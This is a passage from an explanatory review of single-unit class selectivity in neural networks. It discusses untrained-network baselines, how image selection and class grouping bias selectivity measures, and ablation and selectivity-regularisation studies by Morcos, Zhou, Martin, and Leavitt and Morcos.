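Splitting the data in half leaves less for each step, so when two classes score nearly the same, the wrong one may be selected. Swapping the halves and averaging the results recovers some of the lost precision. If the two halves give different top classes, it may be wrong to name one class as the unit's preference. The split does not help if near-duplicates of the same photograph fall in both halves.

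### Networks before training

Shuffling the labels gives the score a unit would get with no class information. An untrained network is a stricter comparison, because similar inputs tend to produce similar activations even before training.

Martin tried to reproduce the localist units that Bowers's group found, which originally required a minimal gap of 0.5, but the largest gap in any trained network was 0.47. For comparison, Martin also measured minimal gaps in 72 untrained recurrent networks, each with 200 hidden units and a vocabulary of 30 or 300 words. One untrained network had a unit with a gap of 0.498 for a single word, just short of the criterion.

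That unit was the most extreme of about 57,600 cases, counting each unit once at every position in a list. It came from a network whose starting weights ranged from −1 to 1. With two methods that set smaller starting weights, the largest gaps were 0.25 and 0.13. A suitable baseline must therefore use the same starting weights, design and inputs as the trained network.

The result for ordinary cases is more telling. Martin counted a unit as letter-selective if any gap, ON or OFF, separated the words containing a letter from all other words. Trained networks had 12.3 to 13.4 such units on average, depending on the starting weights, and untrained networks had 12.5 to 13.3. Martin scored trained networks only on the items they recalled correctly and untrained networks on all items, but this difference probably matters little because nearly all the letter-selective units came from the 30-word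 vocabulary, which the trained networks recalled almost without error.

Martin had expected such units to be very rare. Each letter appears in three of the 30 words, so the chance that those three words take the top three or bottom three places is

2 × (3/30) × (2/29) × (1/28) = 0.00049,

or about one unit in 2,000. In fact, 22 to 29 of the 200 units in untrained networks were letter-selective, and Martin concedes that the estimate was "way off".

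Part of the error is the best-of-many problem, because the figure covers only one given letter. The thirty three-letter words use each letter three times, so there are 30 letters to search, which raises the chance to about 1.5%, or three units per network. The remaining gap, a factor of about eight, probably arises because words that share a letter also share part of their input pattern, which makes some orderings more likely than others.

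Many of these units would correctly pass a permutation test, since their activations do carry information about letters. This does not show that the networks learned to represent letters in single units, because untrained networks have a similar number of such units. However, similar counts do not prove that training left each unit unchanged.

The result does not account for the original finding. Bowers's group found letter-selective units with the larger vocabulary, where each letter appears in 30 of 300 words and gaps are far less likely to arise by chance. Martin's untrained networks had almost no such units in that condition, and Martin accepts that the original units were probably learned.

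### Which images to include

Every check so far uses a fixed set of images, but choosing different images can change the score. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) found neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning in one collection of text and a completely different meaning in another.

Keeping only correctly classified images usually makes a unit look more selective. Suppose class A has 1,000 images and the network classifies 600 of them correctly. A unit is above its threshold for 540 of those 600, but for only 120 of the other 400. It is also above its threshold for 300 images from other classes, 200 of which the network misclassifies.

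| Images included | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Correctly classified only | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Both rows are correct, but the second describes only how the unit behaves when the network classifies an image correctly. The gap between the rows will be largest for classes that the network often misclassifies. Gale and colleagues discarded about 45% of their photographs as misclassified, but probably few Monarch butterflies, because 1,241 remained and the average class began with about 1,300. Scores for that class would therefore change less than those for most classes. Discarding misclassified images also means that two networks with different error rates will be scored on different sets of images. Scoring both on all images, or on the images that both classify correctly, avoids this.

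The same filter makes class sizes unequal, which biases the measures in opposite directions. Maximum informedness favours small classes because their scores are noisier. Suppose 990 classes have 1,000 images each and ten classes have 20. For a unit with no class information, the ten small classes raise the typical best score from 0.06 to 0.24, and one of them almost always has the best score. Top-k precision favours large classes, because a class with 20% of the images will fill about 20% of the top places by chance. Drawing the same number of images from each class removes both biases, and repeating the draw shows how much the score depends on which images were included.

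Finely divided classes cause a different problem. ImageNet, for example, has three bus classes, which Gale and colleagues combined when they tested bus filters. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for every bus and 0 for everything else, in a dataset of 1,000 equally sized classes.

| Measure | One of the three bus classes | All three combined |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal gap | 0 | 1 |
| Recall at 95% precision | 0 | 1 |
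| Precision above a threshold of 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Label correlation | 0.58 | 1 |
| CCMAS | 0.996 | 1 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.998 | 1 |

Scoring a perfect bus unit for only one class of bus amounts to a Missing Labels test that removes two thirds of the labels. The first four measures give the unit a poor or middling score. The last two give it a nearly perfect score for trolleybuses, although two thirds of the images that activate it show other kinds of bus.

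Combining related classes solves this if the groups are fixed in advance, for example from WordNet. Adding 400 groups to 1,000 classes barely affects the chance level, because that level depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. An analyst who instead groups whichever classes activate the unit is searching a vast number of combinations, and so needs to choose the group on one half of the images and score it on the other.

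## Whether a selective unit matters to the network's answers

A selectivity score depends on how a unit's activations relate to the classes, but not on what the rest of the network does with those activations. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for every bus and 0 for everything else, but every weight leading out of it is zero. It would get a perfect score, yet removing it would not change any of the network's answers. A unit that responds to vertical edges could have a low score for every class and still help the network to recognise many of them. High selectivity therefore shows that a unit is associated with a class, but an intervention, usually ablation, is needed to find out whether the network uses the unit.

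### Switching units off

In ablation, a researcher switches off one unit in a trained network, runs the test images through again and records how much worse the answers get, then restores the unit before testing the next. Morcos and colleagues fixed the unit's activation at zero. Zhou and colleagues, in the 2018 study that used output correlation, set the unit's weights and bias to zero. This also makes the activation of a plain ReLU unit zero, but would leave a sigmoid unit at 0.5.

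Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation did more damage than fixing it at zero. This may be because many ReLU units are at zero for most images, so they seldom take their average value.

A large loss of accuracy when a unit is removed shows that the network relied on it, but a unit can matter even if removing it causes no loss. If two units carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, even though the network would fail without both. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Amjad and colleagues in which removing selective units one at a time suggested they were unimportant, but removing them cumulatively suggested they helped the network.

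### Overall performance or the worst-hit class

Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's CCMAS with how much removing the unit damaged the whole network. They measured damage by the test loss, which rises as the network gives less probability to the correct answers. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing others. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

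According to Martin, the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from the early layers, and the final layers, where selectivity was highest, showed no relationship. Martin suggests that early filters detect simple patterns that many classes share, and that removing one of 64 filters in an early layer harms the network more than removing one of 512 in a late layer. Layer size could explain a correlation across layers, but not within a single layer.

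Zhou and colleagues argued that overall accuracy hides damage to individual classes. In their main example, removing the bed unit from the network trained on 365 kinds of place lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. With 365 classes of equal size, a loss of 23 percentage points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

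The same pattern held across the last convolutional layer. For more than half of its filters, removing that filter alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. The largest drop was 50%, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%. Removing the ten filters most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by over 40% on average, whereas removing randomly chosen filters had almost no effect.

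Picking the worst-hit class out of hundreds exaggerates the damage, just as picking the best class exaggerates selectivity. Suppose that removing a unit turns a random 1% of answers from right to wrong and another 1% from wrong to right. With 200 test images per class, as in the places data, the worst-hit of 365 classes would typically lose about 3 percentage points of accuracy by chance. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 test images each, it would lose about 8 points. Many of the reported losses are much larger than these chance losses. Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units as a comparison, and this hurt the worst-hit classes less than removing single units did.

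Removing units with higher CCMAS tended to do less damage to overall accuracy, in line with the CIFAR-10 result, but more damage to the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues describe the correlation between CCMAS and worst-class damage as particularly strong, while Martin calls it weak. The correlation also doesn't show whether a unit was selective for the class that suffered most, because the class with the highest CCMAS could differ from the class with the largest loss.

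To test this more directly, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a filter's worst-hit class from its CCMAS for every class. They trained it on filters from three networks and tested it on filters from two others, where it was right for 38% of them. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, so the scores contain useful information. However, the classifier could learn that a high score for one class often goes with damage to another, so its accuracy doesn't measure how often a filter's most selective class was also the worst hit.

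### Martin's test with three measures

Martin compared those two classes directly, using precision, maximum informedness and CCMAS. The network had 704 units, made up of 192 filters across four convolutional layers and 512 units in a fully connected layer. It classified 76% of 12,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Martin scored each unit on the correctly classified images, calculating precision from the 100 that activated the unit most, or from all that activated it if there were fewer than 100.

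| | CCMAS | Precision | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of selectivity with a smaller overall loss | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Correlation of selectivity for the worst-hit class with the size of its loss | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Units whose most selective class was the worst hit | 20% | 17% | 20% |

If units' most selective classes were spread evenly over the ten classes, about 10% of units would be most selective for the class harmed most by chance alone. The actual figures are higher, but for at least four units in five, the two classes differed.

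A unit can score high on a selectivity measure without being important to the network's answers. One unit was active for only a single picture of a cat, which gave it a CCMAS of 1.0. Removing it had no important effect on any class, as one would expect of a sparse unit with an inflated score. But removing the unit with the highest informedness, 0.72 for cars, also had no important effect. Removing the unit with the highest precision, 0.97 for cars, did reduce performance on that class by 15%.

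The most damaging ablation lowered the network's overall accuracy by 15% and its accuracy on deer by 77%, although all three measures rated the ablated filter most selective for horses. Other classes lost accuracy too, so the filter was not specialized for a single class. Across the network, the loss in the worst-hit class correlated with the overall loss at 0.89, so a large loss in one class usually came with losses in others. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units mattered to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none.

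Martin therefore added a second measure of damage, each class's share of all the correct answers lost. The most selective class had the largest share for 31% of units by CCMAS, 28% by precision and 29% by informedness. It was the worst-hit class less often, perhaps because the loss in the table is relative to a class's accuracy before ablation. A fall from 60% to 45% counts as a 25% loss, so classes that the network already classified poorly can easily come out as the worst hit.

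Martin also trained classifiers on the scores for all ten classes. They predicted the worst-hit class correctly for 23% to 32% of the test units, depending on the measure, whereas always naming the same class would have been right for 48%. The classifiers trained on precision and on informedness each predicted the class with the largest share of the damage correctly for 42% of the units, and the one trained on CCMAS did so for 33%, compared with 26% for always naming the same class.

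Only 36 units, about 5% of the network, lowered accuracy on a class by more than 5% when removed and did more than half of their damage to one class. Their average informedness was 0.32, slightly below the network's average of 0.36, and their average CCMAS was 0.15, compared with 0.44 for the network. The class for which a unit had the highest informedness was also the class it damaged most in 15 of the 36 cases (42%), compared with 29% across the whole network.

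A difficulty with these comparisons is that they combine all the layers.

| Layer | Units | Average CCMAS | Average informedness | Average loss in the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 32 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 7% |
| Convolutional 2 | 32 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 18% |
| Convolutional 3 | 64 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 6% |
| Convolutional 4 | 64 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 7% |
| Fully connected | 512 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 1% |

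The fully connected layer has nearly three quarters of the units and the highest selectivity, but removing any one of its 512 units does little damage. Selective units would therefore seem unimportant in the combined data even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within every layer. Combining the layers could also hide a tendency for selective units to matter more within a layer. This problem has less effect on the mismatch between the class a unit is most selective for and the class most harmed by removing it, because that comparison is made within one unit.

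### Training for more or less selectivity

Ablation also cannot establish whether a network needed selective units in the first place, since it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. Leavitt and Morcos changed the selectivity of whole networks during training instead. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

training loss = classification loss − α × average CCMAS.

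Selectivity is averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, excluding the output layer. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and an α of zero leaves training unchanged. Each network was trained 20 times at each setting.

| Network | CCMAS without the extra term | Reduction in CCMAS | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 200 classes | 0.35 | 1.6-fold | up 2 points |
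| ResNet18, 200 classes | 0.35 | 3-fold | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 20-fold | down about 2% |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 5-fold | down 0.5% |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 10-fold | down about 1% |

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest setting, an α of 0.1. In ResNet18, accuracy fell from about 52% to about 25% when α reached 5. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance, and can reduce it. They limit this conclusion to image classifiers of this type.

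A network's CCMAS might fall without its units becoming less selective, if their baseline activations rise. Leavitt and Morcos partly rule this out by also measuring precision, which depends only on the ranking of the activations. Precision fell consistently as the penalty grew, so the units did become less selective. However, a 20-fold reduction in CCMAS does not mean a 20-fold reduction in selectivity. With ten equal classes, precision can fall at most tenfold, from 1 to 0.1.

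The network could also have moved the selectivity from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest CCMAS and found that these also became less selective under the penalty, but in the last two convolutional layers the highest attainable score hardly changed. The network may not need selective units in those two layers because later layers can still obtain class-selective signals by combining several units.

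### Did the extra term reward sparse units?

Martin's work on sparse units suggests an objection to the experiments that raised CCMAS. Since sparseness inflates CCMAS, a network trained to raise it could do so by silencing its units for nearly every image. Accuracy would then fall because the units carried less information, and the experiment would not show that real class selectivity is harmful.

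Leavitt and Morcos anticipated this problem and counted how many images activated each unit. In ResNet18, the share of units that were inactive for at least half of the images exceeded 10% only when α reached 10, but accuracy had already fallen by more than 4% at lower values. ResNet20 had more sparse units as α grew, but at an α of 0.7, when accuracy had already dropped by 5%, most of its units were still active for over 80% of images.

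This answers the objection for exact zeros, but CCMAS can be inflated without them. If the count used each filter's average over its map, as the index does, a filter with a faint response in one corner would count as active. A filter that responded faintly to most images and strongly to a few from one class would pass the check and still have an inflated score.

Dead units, which are inactive for every image, could also have caused the collapse in accuracy, because ResNet20 had many more of them at high settings. Leavitt and Morcos replaced the ReLU with a leaky version, which lets through part of a negative sum so that the unit can still learn. This eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still collapsed.

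Their precision test is the strongest reply. They set k to the number of test images per class, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for the 200-class dataset, even for sparse units. They note that a unit active for only ten pictures of cats would have a CCMAS of 1 but a precision of 0.11.

In ResNet18, precision rose consistently with α. In ResNet20, it did so only at small values of α, and Leavitt and Morcos accept that sparseness is a likely reason the relationship did not hold at larger ones. The objection may therefore account for some of the losses at large α in ResNet20, but it does not explain the losses at small α, where precision and CCMAS rose while accuracy fell. Leavitt and Morcos did not test maximum informedness, but a rise in precision at this k means more hits and fewer false alarms.

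### How much the inflated scores mattered

Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues reached different conclusions because they defined damage differently. Their results on overall performance broadly agree. Both used CCMAS to measure selectivity, so inflated scores cannot explain the difference.

The other measures Zhou and colleagues used did not predict damage much better either. Their classifier was right for 38.1% of filters with CCMAS, 38.3% with output correlation and 38.7% with the IoU from Network Dissection. If they tested all 512 filters in the two networks, that is 195, 196 and 198 correct predictions.

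Inflated selectivity scores may have exaggerated the claim that selective units matter less to overall performance. In Martin's network, the correlation between selectivity and a smaller overall loss was 0.43 with CCMAS but 0.09 with maximum informedness. Sparse units with inflated scores probably contributed to this difference. But CCMAS also varies much more than informedness across the network's layers, so differences between layers could explain part of it.

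Replacing CCMAS did not make selectivity a good guide to importance. For 137 units, informedness correctly identified the class most harmed by removing the unit, the same number as CCMAS. Even perfect separation does not guarantee that a unit matters. Martin reports that removing eight of the 33 selective units in the word-list network of Bowers and colleagues had no effect. In the face study by Lado and Dobs, the index that resembles CCMAS matched ablation damage better than the other three scores did, so that study does not suggest that CCMAS was the main obstacle either.
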